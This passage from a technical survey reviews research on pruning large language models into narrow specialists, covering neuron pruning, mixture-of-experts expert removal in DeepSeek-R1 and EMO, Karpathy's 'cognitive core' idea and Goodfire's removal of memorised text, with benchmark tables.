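Some of the low-scoring neurons were evidently useful for maths too, even though they were more active in conversation. The larger maths model, with 7 billion weights, solved 94.5% of a set of school arithmetic problems. Its score fell to 85.7% without the lowest-scoring 20% of neurons and to 57.9% without the lowest 35%. Fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss, raising these scores to 88.3% and 73.8%.

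A skill may therefore depend on a small group of essential neurons and on smaller contributions from many others. If so, destroying one skill is easier than keeping it and destroying the rest. Removing the most specialised neurons can disable maths, but a model stripped down to maths still needs many neurons that also do other things.

### What happened to the other skills

The most important gap in the MIT study is that Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, a limitation they acknowledge. They likewise tested their even-digit networks only on even digits. The experiments show that pruning can produce a small model that predicts Python well, but not whether that model has lost unrelated knowledge, such as Roman history or chemistry.

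Either outcome was plausible. Removing 95% of a model's neurons must destroy a great deal. But the parity networks often kept some of a skill that the researchers were trying to remove. Python files also contain plenty of English, including comments, variables named after real things, and lists of countries or chemical elements, so retraining on them may preserve some general knowledge.

A better test would measure the model's knowledge of history, chemistry and medicine before and after pruning, and compare the results with those of a randomly pruned model of the same size. If both models lost the same knowledge, the loss would come from having fewer neurons, and the targeting would not have made the model narrower.

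Siam and colleagues did part of this. Removing the neurons with the lowest maths or programming scores changed the models' answers in conversation and question answering more than random pruning did, which suggests the targeting had some effect. However, they measured how closely the answers matched the original model's, and a differently worded answer can still be correct.

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) also checked for losses outside the task, in a mixture-of-experts model. With half its experts removed, the model scored 0.896 on a programming test, against 0.890 for the original, and almost all the damage was outside programming. But a lower average on general tests doesn't show that the model has lost its ability in any particular subject. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the related point that total scores don't show which problems a pruned model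 can still solve.

### Two pruning methods designed for specialists

Michaud and colleagues note that they chose neurons in a simple way and that a more sophisticated method might separate skills better. Two other methods from 2025 were designed to choose more carefully, though mainly to preserve ability.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, describe a method called Cus-Prun. It defines a specialist by language, domain and task, such as Korean legal summarisation. The researchers collect a set of documents for each part of the definition. The Korean set covers many subjects and tasks, the legal set covers many languages, and the summarisation set covers many languages and subjects. For every neuron, they measure how much a layer's output changes when the neuron is missing:

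relevance = ‖h_without(c) − h(c)‖

where h(c) is the layer's normal output for document c, and the bars mean the overall size of the difference. Cus-Prun deletes a neuron only if it ranks among the least relevant for all three sets. It needs no retraining afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method at several levels on Llama3-8B. The specialist score averages results on exam questions in several languages, medical questions, and a task about Amazon product reviews. MMLU is a general test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

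| Share of the model removed | Specialist score | MMLU | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 63.1 | 1× |
| 25% | 53.3 | 51.9 | 1.3× |
| 35% | 51.4 | 50.2 | 1.5× |
| 45% | 50.6 | 48.4 | 1.8× |

This is a good result for pruning without retraining. Models pruned with ShortGPT, which removes entire layers, scored only 24.6 on the specialist tasks after a 25% cut and 10.2 after a 44% cut. But Cus-Prun's specialists aren't very narrow. With 45% of the model removed, they kept 77% of the original MMLU score, or about 61% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions.

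The deletion rule helps explain why general ability survives. The Korean legal summariser keeps neurons that help with French contracts, because they are relevant to the legal set, and neurons that help with Korean cookery, because they are relevant to the Korean set. Zhao and colleagues count the surviving ability as an advantage. It would be for many customers, but it would be a failure for someone trying to remove dangerous knowledge.

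Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, adapted an existing method called Wanda, which scores individual weights. A weight's score is its square multiplied by the average square of the signal that reaches it:

S_ij = W_ij² × average of x_j²

A large weight that rarely receives a signal can therefore score lower than a small weight in constant use. Wanda normally measures the signals on general text. Tian and colleagues used both general text and task data, with 128 samples of each. Each channel carries the signal to a group of weights. If a channel was clearly more active on one kind of text, they used the score from that kind. If it was about equally active on both, they added the two scores, which gives shared channels extra protection from pruning.

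They tested the method on Qwen3-32B and averaged its scores on MMLU, medical exam questions and school science questions:

| Weights removed | Wanda | Task-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.46% | 72.46% |
| 50% | 67.34% | 68.36% |
| 75% | 34.00% | 35.37% |
| 90% | 24.80% | 25.55% |

The task data raised the score by about one point at each pruning level, a small gain compared with the loss from heavier pruning. At 90% pruning, both versions did little better than guessing. Removing half the weights in a regular pattern that some chips can exploit lowered the score more than removing them freely. With that pattern, the task-aware version scored 60.30%, only a third of a point above Wanda.

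Tian and colleagues didn't check whether their pruned models had lost other skills, and their method wasn't designed to remove any. It protects weights that matter only for general text as well as those that matter for the task, and MMLU, with its 57 subjects, was already a very broad "task". The two methods' scores aren't directly comparable, because the models and tests differ and Cus-Prun removes entire neurons. But neither method provides good evidence that careful pruning can confine a model to one job.

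### Many circuits or one algorithm

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes general models capable. Such a model may have learned a huge number of separate circuits, each a group of connected features that does a particular kind of work. If so, a developer could in principle move the circuits for payroll into a small network and get a specialist as good as the original. The circuits might be spread over many neurons, which would make this difficult but not impossible.

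The other possibility is that intelligence comes mostly from what they call "a single unified algorithm". A general model would then be good at payroll for much the same reasons it is good at chemistry, and a specialist without the full algorithm would be worse at its own job. One that kept the full algorithm might lack facts about chemistry but could probably learn them quickly.

The pruning experiments don't settle whether the model uses separate circuits for different tasks. Removing a few specialised neurons made its maths collapse, which fits separate circuits, but a general algorithm could also depend on those neurons to handle numbers. Predicting the next token of ordinary Python is also a poor test, because a model can do much of it by recognising familiar patterns. A better test would give a pruned specialist and its parent a kind of payroll bug that neither had seen before, such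 as one that appears only when the clocks go back during a night shift. If the specialist did as well as its parent on many such problems, that would be evidence for separate circuits.

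## Keeping only some experts: DeepSeek-R1 and EMO

A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into parts, called experts. This may make it easier to cut down than an ordinary network if the experts specialise in different subjects, such as payroll and chemistry, but they may not. Researchers have tried deleting experts from existing models, including DeepSeek-R1, and have trained a model called EMO specifically to be divided.

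### How a router picks experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router uses a token's running list of numbers to give each expert a share, with the shares totalling 100%. The layer runs only the experts with the largest shares, rescales those shares to total 100%, and adds the experts' outputs, weighted by the rescaled shares, to the list.

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two of them for each token. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but these have two. For the word "overtime", the router might produce this:

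| Expert | Router's share | Rescaled weight | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.6 | (2, 0) |
| B | 10% | not used | not computed |
| C | 15% | not used | not computed |
| D | 30% | 0.4 | (0, 5) |

The layer adds 0.6 × (2, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 5) = (1.2, 2.0) to the list and computes nothing for B and C.

If a developer deletes expert A, the router's top two become D and C, with rescaled weights of about 0.67 and 0.33. If C's output is (3, 0), the layer now adds roughly (1.0, 3.3). Later layers receive a different input, but the model may still reach the right answer. The damage depends on how often the router would have chosen A and how well the substitutes replace it.

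Experts B and C take up memory even while idle. The router chooses experts again in every layer for every token, and fetching them from disk each time would be far too slow, so all of them normally stay in the chips' memory.

This makes large models expensive to run. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that writes out long reasoning before it answers, has 671 billion weights and 256 experts per layer. *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory it needs at about 750 gigabytes with one byte per weight, which takes two machines with eight H800 chips each. Deleting experts reduces the memory needed but hardly changes the computation per token, because the router still picks as many experts as before.

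### Finding a task's experts from 25 examples

Dong and colleagues' pruning method is called EASY-EP. The developer collects 25 problems from the task, has the full model answer them, and runs the problems and answers through the model once more while recording what each expert contributes. Each expert then gets a score:

I = Σ g · ‖e‖ · (1 − sim(h, h′)), summed over all the tokens

Here g is the router's weight for the expert, which is zero when the layer doesn't use it, and ‖e‖ is the size of the expert's output. The token's list is h before the experts act and h′ afterwards. The similarity, sim, is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. The developer keeps the highest-scoring experts in each layer and deletes the others, without retraining the model.

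In the example above, expert A contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and expert D contributes 0.4 × 5 = 2.0, so D counts for more even though the router gave A a higher weight. The last factor makes tokens count more when the layer changes them a lot. D gets 0.02 for a token with a similarity of 0.99, and 0.8 for one with a similarity of 0.6.

These additions to the router's weight make a large difference under heavy pruning. With both additions and 64 experts left in each layer, a version of DeepSeek-R1 pruned for mathematics scored 72.8% on AIME 2024, a difficult American competition for school students. When the researchers selected experts by router weight alone, the score was 2.7%. Adding only the output size raised it to 65.3%, and adding only the similarity factor raised it to 70.0%.

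EASY-EP's scoring needs a single pass through the examples. Testing every possible selection and keeping the one that changes the layer's output least would be more direct, but it is infeasible for DeepSeek-R1 because there are more than 10⁷⁵ ways to choose 128 experts from 256.

Only a few examples are needed because problems in one subject tend to use the same experts. When Dong and colleagues ranked experts by router weight, five programming problems were enough to identify over 90% of the important experts. Different mathematics competitions also shared more than 84% of their top 128 experts.

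The calibration examples need to include the model's answers as well as the problems. A half-sized mathematics specialist scored 79.2% on AIME 2024 when its calibration set had both, 66.0% when it had only the problems, and zero when it consisted of general web text. A calibration set for payroll should therefore include worked repairs as well as bug reports, because the reports alone would show which experts the model uses to read a complaint but might miss some it uses to write code.

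### Half of DeepSeek-R1 on one machine

Dong and colleagues made separate specialists for mathematics, programming, science, medicine, finance and operating a computer, then gave each one tests from its own subject. The averages cover eight tests:

| Experts kept per layer | How the researchers chose them | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | Full model | 67.20 |
| 128 | EASY-EP | 66.55 |
| 128 | Router weight alone | 56.49 |
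| 128 | How often the router picked them | 31.59 |
| 128 | At random | 17.44 |
| 64 | EASY-EP | 45.22 |
| 64 | Router weight alone | 8.75 |
| 64 | At random | 3.26 |

Removing half the experts barely reduced performance if the researchers chose them well. Choosing at random worked much worse than it did in the MIT experiments with neurons, but the MIT model had thousands of steps of retraining to recover.

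The score of 66.55 is for the six specialists together. A single half-sized model that had to cover all six subjects averaged 61.47, still more than 90% of the full model's score. Its drop from the full model was nine times as large as the specialists'.

The half-sized model fits on one machine with eight H800 chips. That machine processed about 1.5 times as much text per second as two machines running the full model, or 2.99 times as much per machine. For requests with longer inputs, the per-machine figure was 2.52 times. Much of the gain comes from not having to send data between machines. As with smaller specialists, the saving depends on having enough work to keep the chips busy.

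With 64 experts per layer, the losses were very uneven across specialists. The science specialist still scored 67.5%, compared with 70.9% for the full model, but the medical specialist fell from 92.7% to 26.6%. When Dong and colleagues made the same cut to DeepSeek-V3-0324, a related model that doesn't write out long reasoning first, it kept 84.6% on the medical test, and its overall average fell only from 54.08 to 49.19. They suspect that heavy pruning harms R1's ability to sustain a long answer, which could make it fail the medical test even if it kept the relevant knowledge.

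### Removing the mathematics experts

Dong and colleagues also tested whether a model loses its ability in a subject when the experts specific to that subject are deleted. For each of mathematics, science and programming, they listed the 128 experts per layer with the most router weight. They then deleted the experts that appeared only on the mathematics list, and did the same for the other two subjects.

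| Experts deleted | AIME 2024 | Graduate science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.08 | 70.91 | 63.32 |
| Those specific to mathematics | 67.33 | 69.19 | 65.27 |
| Those specific to science | 79.33 | 59.09 | 61.07 |
| Those specific to programming | 78.67 | 71.72 | 55.68 |

Each deletion mainly harmed its own subject, which is good evidence that some experts specialise. But deleting the mathematics experts did not remove the model's mathematical ability, since it still solved about 20 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, down from about 23. When the researchers made their lists with EASY-EP's scores, the AIME result fell only to 72.67, possibly because those lists overlapped more and left fewer experts to delete.

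The two results are compatible because a model can contain several sets of experts that are each able to do mathematics. A developer who wants a cheap mathematics model has to find only one such set, but someone who wants a model that can't do mathematics has to break all of them, including those made up of experts that the model also needs for science and programming.

Dong and colleagues also tested the specialists outside their subjects, which the MIT study of pruned language models didn't do. Their scores for a randomly pruned model of the same size make a useful comparison:

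| Test | Full model | Mathematics specialist | Random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 63.3 | 46.1 | 21.0 |
| Graduate science | 70.9 | 46.9 | 35.0 |
| Medicine | 92.7 | 46.4 | 57.7 |
| Finance | 82.1 | 58.2 | 0.0 |
| Operating a computer | 40.5 | 3.5 | 7.6 |

The mathematics specialist was considerably narrower than the full model. It did worse at medicine and operating a computer than the model that kept a random half of the experts, so the choice of experts lowered those scores beyond the effect of making the model smaller. But it kept nearly three quarters of the full model's programming score and two thirds of its science score. The science specialist still scored 64.6% on the mathematics test AIME 2024.

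Even the low scores are weak evidence of lost knowledge. The random half scored zero in finance, which is worse than blind guessing would achieve on a multiple-choice test, so it probably failed to give usable answers. Some of the mathematics specialist's failures may have the same cause, particularly at operating a computer, where one badly formed command can ruin a task.

Dong and colleagues found that different subjects share many of their most important experts in the early layers and fewer in the middle and later ones. They suggest that pruning for one subject keeps a core of experts that the model uses for reasoning in general, which may explain why the pruned model keeps so much of its ability. This is still a hypothesis, because they didn't identify those experts or test what happens without them.

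### REAP and the choice of calibration text

EASY-EP adds up an expert's contributions, which favours experts that the model uses often. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, take an average instead:

S = (1/n) · Σ g · ‖f‖, summed over the n tokens for which the router picks the expert

Here g is again the router's weight and ‖f‖ is the size of the expert's output. Suppose one expert contributes 0.5 to each of 1,000 tokens and another contributes 4 to each of 10 tokens. The first has the larger total, 500 against 40, but REAP ranks the second higher because its average is eight times as high. In the payroll model, ranking by average might keep an expert that matters only when a calculation involves 29 February.

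Lasby and colleagues, who mostly work at the chip company Cerebras, tested REAP on models with up to a trillion weights. The largest, Kimi K2, has 384 experts per layer. After they removed half of these, its average on two programming tests fell only from 63.1% to 62.4%. Its score rose from 55.4% to 57.6% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in existing software and so comes closest to the payroll job. But its average on eight multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 78.0% to 64.3%, and its score for using tools over several turns of conversation fell from 35.5% to 16.4%, even though the calibration set included examples of tool use.

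The choice of calibration text can matter more than the formula. Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Qwen3-30B, a smaller model with 128 experts per layer, using either programming examples or general web text to choose them:

| Calibration text | Programming | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Programming examples | 54.1% | 50.3% |
| General web text | 21.7% | 58.0% |

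The model kept nearly all its programming ability when it was pruned with programming examples. Pruning with web text removed most of that ability but led to somewhat better scores on the multiple-choice tests. Other models lost even more of their programming ability when pruned with web text. ERNIE-4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored 44.1% on programming after pruning with programming examples and 0.8% after pruning with web text.

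*OMP-MoE* (2026) supports this finding with a different pruning method. With half its experts removed using a mathematical calibration set, Qwen3-30B scored 89.8% on school arithmetic, slightly above the full model's 89.1%. With a programming set instead, it scored 89.6% on HumanEval, against the full model's 93.3%. The method did better than REAP and EASY-EP with the same calibration text, so the rule for choosing experts still matters when the text is suitable.

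Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, found less reason to worry about the calibration text. They pruned gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, aiming to keep it general. They could remove about half its experts before its scores fell below the full model's, and using more than a small sample of calibration text didn't reliably help. General web text worked about as well as mathematical problems. The model pruned with web text scored 38.9% on a mathematics test and 61.7% on MMLU, the test of 57 subjects, while the one pruned with mathematical problems scored 40.8% and 58.5%.

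Both of those pruned models beat the full one, which scored 36.5% and 56.3%. Deleting experts can't add knowledge, so the scores probably also depend on something else, such as how well the model handles the test format. Salim and colleagues also relied largely on multiple-choice questions and didn't ask the model to write programs. Lasby and colleagues found that web text was slightly better for multiple choice too, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. A broad sample suits a model that should stay general, but a specialist needs examples of its own task, especially if that task involves writing something long and exact.

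### Cheaper ways to save memory

Developers can also merge similar experts instead of deleting some of them. Merging keeps something of each expert, but Lasby and colleagues found that it harmed the model's code and other long answers more than deletion did. When they halved the number of experts in Qwen3-30B, the model scored 39.7% and 36.4% on programming with two merging methods, compared with 54.1% with REAP, which deletes experts.

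They explain the difference by what merging does to the router. Suppose it mixes experts i and j in a ratio of 80 to 20 for one word and 10 to 90 for the next. A merged expert has one fixed mixture, so it will be wrong for at least one of those words. Under some simplifying assumptions, the smallest possible error is roughly

E[(gᵢ + gⱼ)²] × Var(r) × E[‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖²]

where r is expert i's share of the pair's combined weight, E means the average over tokens, and Var is the variance. The error disappears only if the ratio never changes or the two experts always give the same output. Deleting an expert also causes errors, but it leaves the router free to adjust all the others.

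Storing the weights less precisely often beats both methods. Qwen3-30B normally uses 16 bits for each weight and scored 81.4% on one set of programming tests. Rounding the weights to 4 bits cut the file to a quarter of its size and lowered the score to 80.5%. Removing half the experts instead halved the file and lowered the score to 78.0%. Doing both cut the file to an eighth of its original size, with a score of 77.6%. A company that only wants to save memory should therefore try rounding first, which also keeps the model general.

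### EMO: training a model to come apart

The methods so far look for useful divisions in models that weren't trained to have them. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) built the divisions in from the start. They did part of the work at the research institute Ai2, whose announcement, also titled *EMO* (8 May 2026), presents a model from which users can take an eighth of the experts for a single task.

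EMO has 14 billion weights, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that is always on, and uses eight at a time. In ordinary training, every token can use any expert, so a single page may use nearly all of them. EMO's training restricts all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts, on the assumption that most documents stay on one subject.

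To choose the pool, the training program averages the router's shares over all T tokens in the document and keeps the d experts with the highest averages:

D = the top d experts by (1/T) · Σ pₜ

where pₜ is the router's list of shares for token t. Suppose a page about overtime has average shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% for experts A to E, and the pool size is three. Every token on that page must then use A, B or C. If the router would have picked A and D for the word "Thursday", it has to replace D with B or C. A recipe can have a different pool. Over a trillion tokens of text, experts that share a pool learn to work together, and nobody has to label the documents by subject.

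Two details proved important. Wang and colleagues varied the pool size at random from document to document, because a model trained only with pools of 32 did worse when they later kept a different number of experts. They also changed how they calculated the standard training penalty for giving some experts much more work than others. Calculating this penalty over only a few documents pushes the model to spread each document's tokens over many experts, which is the opposite of what the pools are for. They calculated it over a much larger batch, so that a page on payroll and a recipe could use different experts while the total work stayed balanced.

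To make a specialist, they used sample questions from one subject to find the experts with the highest average router shares and discarded the rest. As few as five questions were enough. These are EMO's scores without any further training, averaged over subjects, with a separate selection of experts for each subject:

| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | School arithmetic |
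|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 14.7% | 6.9% |

Keeping 25% of the experts lowered scores on the two knowledge tests by about 1 point, and keeping 12.5% lowered them by about 3. An ordinary model with the same design and training text lost about 10 points at 25% and about 15 at 12.5%.

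EMO is a small research model, and its low scores make the losses look smaller than they are. Random guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so the full model is only 17.8 points above chance, and the specialists with 16 experts lose about a sixth of that margin. The ordinary model does much worse, because it starts at 42.4% and a loss of 15 points leaves it barely above chance.

Wang and colleagues examined what the experts had specialised in by grouping tokens that used similar experts. In the ordinary model, the groups were categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Almost any page of English contains these, so a copy specialised for payroll would still need the experts that handle them. EMO's groups were closer to subjects, such as health, news reporting, and American politics and elections.

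### What EMO gives up

EMO's specialists did poorly on questions that don't belong to one subject. MMLU has a category called "other" for miscellaneous questions. In earlier experiments with less training, specialists with 32 or 8 experts did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch. On the named subjects, the specialists matched or beat such models.

Wang and colleagues consider this a natural result of putting abilities in separate places, and they leave the category out of their averages. Leaving it out is reasonable for measuring how well specialists do their own jobs, but the losses of 1 and 3 points therefore apply only to jobs with clear boundaries. Fixing a payroll bug draws on several subjects, and there may be no single group of experts that covers them all.

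The full EMO model also scores slightly lower than the ordinary model on four of five measures. Wang and colleagues describe EMO as matching the ordinary model, and it scores 0.4 points higher on MMLU. But it scores 0.8 points lower on both MMLU-Pro and a set of nine multiple-choice tests, 1.8 lower on tests with written answers, and 1.9 lower on school arithmetic. A company training a leading model might hesitate to accept even these modest losses.

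Developers may not have to train a model like EMO from scratch. Wang and colleagues took the ordinary model after its trillion tokens of training and used document pools only for a final 50 billion tokens, about a twentieth as many. The converted model scored 38.8% on MMLU with 32 experts and 35.4% with 16, compared with 41.4% and 39.9% for EMO. Both scores are much better than those of an ordinary model cut down to the same number of experts.

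In another preliminary test, they fine-tuned a 32-expert specialist and then put its experts back into the full model. The full model improved, though it didn't do as well as the specialist alone. This is a small working example of the reabsorbing that Patel imagined.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that developers could switch off groups of experts to control what a model can do, for example by withholding biomedical knowledge from most users. EMO's cleaner divisions should make this easier than it was with DeepSeek-R1, but the researchers didn't remove the biology experts and test the remaining hundred or so on biology. They tested each specialist on its own subject, so the scores show that the chosen experts were enough for that subject. EMO also used large pools of experts for many of its training documents, so plenty of experts had a chance to learn some of each subject.

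### Why DeepSeek-R1 survived and the ordinary model broke

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn to be divisible during training, and that no method of selecting experts afterwards can substitute for this. They tried EASY-EP on their ordinary model. It worked better than their simpler method when they kept many experts, but the scores still fell sharply as they kept fewer. This seems to conflict with the result for DeepSeek-R1, which also wasn't trained to be divisible but lost half its experts with almost no effect.

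| | DeepSeek-R1 | Wang and colleagues' ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 14 billion |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 128 |
| Loss with 50% kept | 0.65 points | not among their headline figures |
| Loss with 25% kept | 22 points | about 10 points |
| Loss with 12.5% kept | not tested | about 15 points |
| Tests | Competition mathematics, programming, science, medicine, finance, computer tasks | Multiple-choice questions by subject, school arithmetic |

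The results conflict much less when compared at the same share of experts. DeepSeek-R1's strong result comes from keeping half its experts, while the ordinary model's main reported failures come from keeping a quarter or an eighth. DeepSeek-R1 also failed with a quarter, and it lost more points because it started from a higher score.

The share of experts kept can't explain everything, because DeepSeek-V3-0324 lost only five points with a quarter of its experts. Its size probably helps, since a quarter of its experts is still 64 per layer and it has nearly 50 times as many weights as the smaller model. That leaves more room for spare experts that can replace missing ones. DeepSeek's experts also seem to have specialised more by subject. Dong and colleagues found that its 16 most important experts per layer for mathematics, science and programming were largely different, whereas the smaller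 model's experts had specialised in different parts of grammar.

The number of experts alone seems less important. Qwen3-30B has 128 experts per layer, like the smaller model, and gpt-oss-20b has only 32, yet both kept much of their ability on at least some tests after losing half their experts.

The measured damage also depends on the test. After the same cut, Qwen3-30B did almost as well as before on programming but much worse on multiple choice. A history question may depend on one fact that a few sample questions didn't cover, so the cut may not preserve it, while most programming problems reuse the same skills. Wang and colleagues' tests lean more towards such single facts than the mathematics and programming tests used on DeepSeek-R1, which lean towards reused skills.

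No experiment has varied the size of the model, the number of experts and the tests one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Wang and colleagues have shown that special training makes a small model far easier to divide. The results for DeepSeek-V3 suggest that a very large model can become fairly divisible without that training. Nobody has yet trained a model of that size with document pools, so how much they would add is also unknown.

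## Karpathy's "cognitive core": removing facts while keeping reasoning

Andrej Karpathy would remove most of the facts a model remembers, on every subject, and keep its ways of thinking, which he calls the "cognitive core". Pruning a model for programming, by contrast, keeps one subject and discards the others.

Karpathy explained the idea in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his view, the first stage of training does two unrelated things. The model picks up facts from the internet, and it develops methods of solving problems, such as working out a new pattern from a few examples in its context. The model learns both from the same text, but Karpathy mostly wants the methods.

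Karpathy suspects that memorised facts harm a model as well as taking up room. People remember details badly, so they have to look for general patterns. A language model can recite a random string of characters after training on it once or twice, and it may rely on its memory even when a problem is unlike anything on the internet.

Karpathy guesses that a good core would need about a billion weights. He thinks today's models are large mainly because they have to compress an internet full of junk. Developers could use a capable model to clean up the training text, then distil a better model into a much smaller one. He expects that in 20 years people will be able to have a productive conversation with a billion-weight model that detects when it lacks a fact and looks it up. He wants the core to keep some basic general knowledge, because a model that had to look up everything couldn't reason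 through anything internally.

Looking things up has an advantage over remembering them because a model keeps only what Karpathy calls a "hazy recollection" of its training text. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, Patel puts the weights at about 0.07 bits per token of training text and the temporary storage at 320 kilobytes per token of context, about 35 million times as much. This difference helps explain why a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context, although storage space isn't the same as usable information.

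Unlike a payroll specialist, which stores the overtime rules and ideally no chemistry, a core would store little about either subject but could do both jobs with the right reference material. Developers could therefore build many specialists from one core, giving each copy its own reference library or some further training. Drexler's minimal learner had a similar role, though it would have to learn even English first. A core would be a poor way to limit what a model can do, however, because changing a specialist's library would change which jobs it could do.

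### Knowing enough to look something up

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. He finds it hard to separate knowledge from intelligence, and says that a version of himself who was equally clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb". He accepts that carrying unneeded facts uses computation, and that many tasks therefore call for a "Minimum Viable Knowledge Base". But he doesn't believe that knowing more is a hindrance, and he thinks a billion weights won't be enough for good conversation.

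Access to a library only partly answers this objection. Suppose an employee works a night shift when the clocks go back, and so works an hour longer than the times on the timesheet suggest. A model that has kept the fact that clocks change can look up the date, but without that fact nothing will prompt it to search, and it will calculate the wrong pay without signalling any doubt.

The two also interpret the same failure differently. When Karpathy wrote nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT, he made his own version of a standard component, and the AI models helping him kept trying to put the standard one back. Karpathy sees this as memory interfering with thought. Mowshowitz has seen similar mistakes, but he thinks they happen because the models cannot let what they are told override what they expect. If he is right, better training could fix the problem without removing any facts.

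### Goodfire's attempt to remove memorised text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, came close to testing Karpathy's idea directly. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), they looked for the parts a model uses to recite its training text, removed them, and measured which abilities remained.

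Their method relies on curvature, which describes how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights change in a particular direction. If a model has memorised a passage word for word, small changes in certain directions ruin its recitation, so the curvature for that passage is high. But different passages depend on different directions, so each of these directions has very low curvature when averaged over a large sample of text. Directions that the model uses for grammar, or for following an argument, matter moderately for nearly all text, so their average curvature is higher. The researchers therefore removed the directions with the lowest average curvature.

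They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. For several of its grids of weights, they recorded the signals going in and how the loss responded to the signals coming out. From these records they split each grid into pieces and estimated the curvature of each piece as

Π_ij = λ_i · μ_j

where μ_j measures how strongly input pattern j occurs in the text, and λ_i measures how strongly the loss responds to output pattern i. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the others. If four pieces had 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the curvature, for example, they would keep the first two. They edited only three layers. Nobody had to list the facts or passages to remove, although the researchers did use known memorised passages to choose the layers.

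The edit cut the share of a set of memorised passages that the model could complete exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method, which requires examples of the text to forget, did nearly as well on the first set but left the model reciting 60% of the quotations.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
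|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

This is good evidence for part of Karpathy's claim. The model lost nearly all its ability to recite these passages, while its logic and its use of supplied text remained almost intact. But the edit didn't produce a cognitive core, because the model still answered most factual questions from memory. It also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words it is choosing among, rose by about 20%.

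The facts that remained were mostly common ones, close to the basic education Karpathy wants a core to keep. Accuracy on countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers changed by only a few points, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original.

One of the published examples is a reason for caution about treating scores above 100% as a sign that losing memories improved the model's reasoning. The problem was to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". The original model answered True, and the edited model gave the correct answer, False. But the edited model's working still wrongly treats "False or not (True)" as True, and it gets the right answer only because it then combines the parts differently.

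### Why arithmetic went with the facts

Arithmetic suffered more than factual recall. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model and the edited one both correctly set up the total as "20 + 80 + 160", but the original gave the answer as 260 and the edited one gave 220. On a harder set of mathematics questions, the score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the score on computer science questions from the same test hardly changed, from 26.1% to 26.3%.

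*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes recalling facts from reasoning by how much a model has to transform information to reach an answer. Recall takes little or no transformation, and calculation is one of the paper's examples of reasoning. This definition groups arithmetic with logic, but in Goodfire's experiment arithmetic behaved more like a collection of facts.

Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. Both would look flat on average, so the experiment can't show whether the model was calculating answers or only recalling them.

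The edit seems to have separated widely used parts of the model from narrowly used ones, which is not quite the same as separating skills from facts. A very common fact can survive while an exact but specialised skill is lost. Other narrow skills, such as converting dates between calendars, might disappear from a core along with the trivia, and developers would find out only by testing for them. It is also unclear whether the surviving logic comes from many shared circuits or one general algorithm.

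Weak arithmetic is easy to remedy, because a core that looks up the overtime rules can also use a calculator to work out the pay. It still has to pick the right numbers to enter, as the edited model did in the sheep problem.

### Giving facts their own store

Another approach is to store facts separately during training, so that they don't have to be removed later. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a system from DeepSeek and Peking University that puts a large lookup table inside a language model.

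An ordinary model has to compute its way to things it could simply look up. When it reads "Diana, Princess of Wales", its first few layers represent Wales as a country, then the title of princess, and only by about the sixth layer the particular person. Engram takes the last two or three tokens, converts them by a fixed formula into positions in the table, and fetches the numbers stored there. A gate then sets how much of this information to use:

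added signal = α · v

where v comes from the table and α is between 0 and 1. If the entry fits the rest of the text, α is high, and if it doesn't, α is close to zero.

The researchers compared two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion weights and the same amount of computation per token. One had 72 experts per layer for the router to choose from. The other had 55, which freed 5.7 billion weights for a table.

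| Test | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
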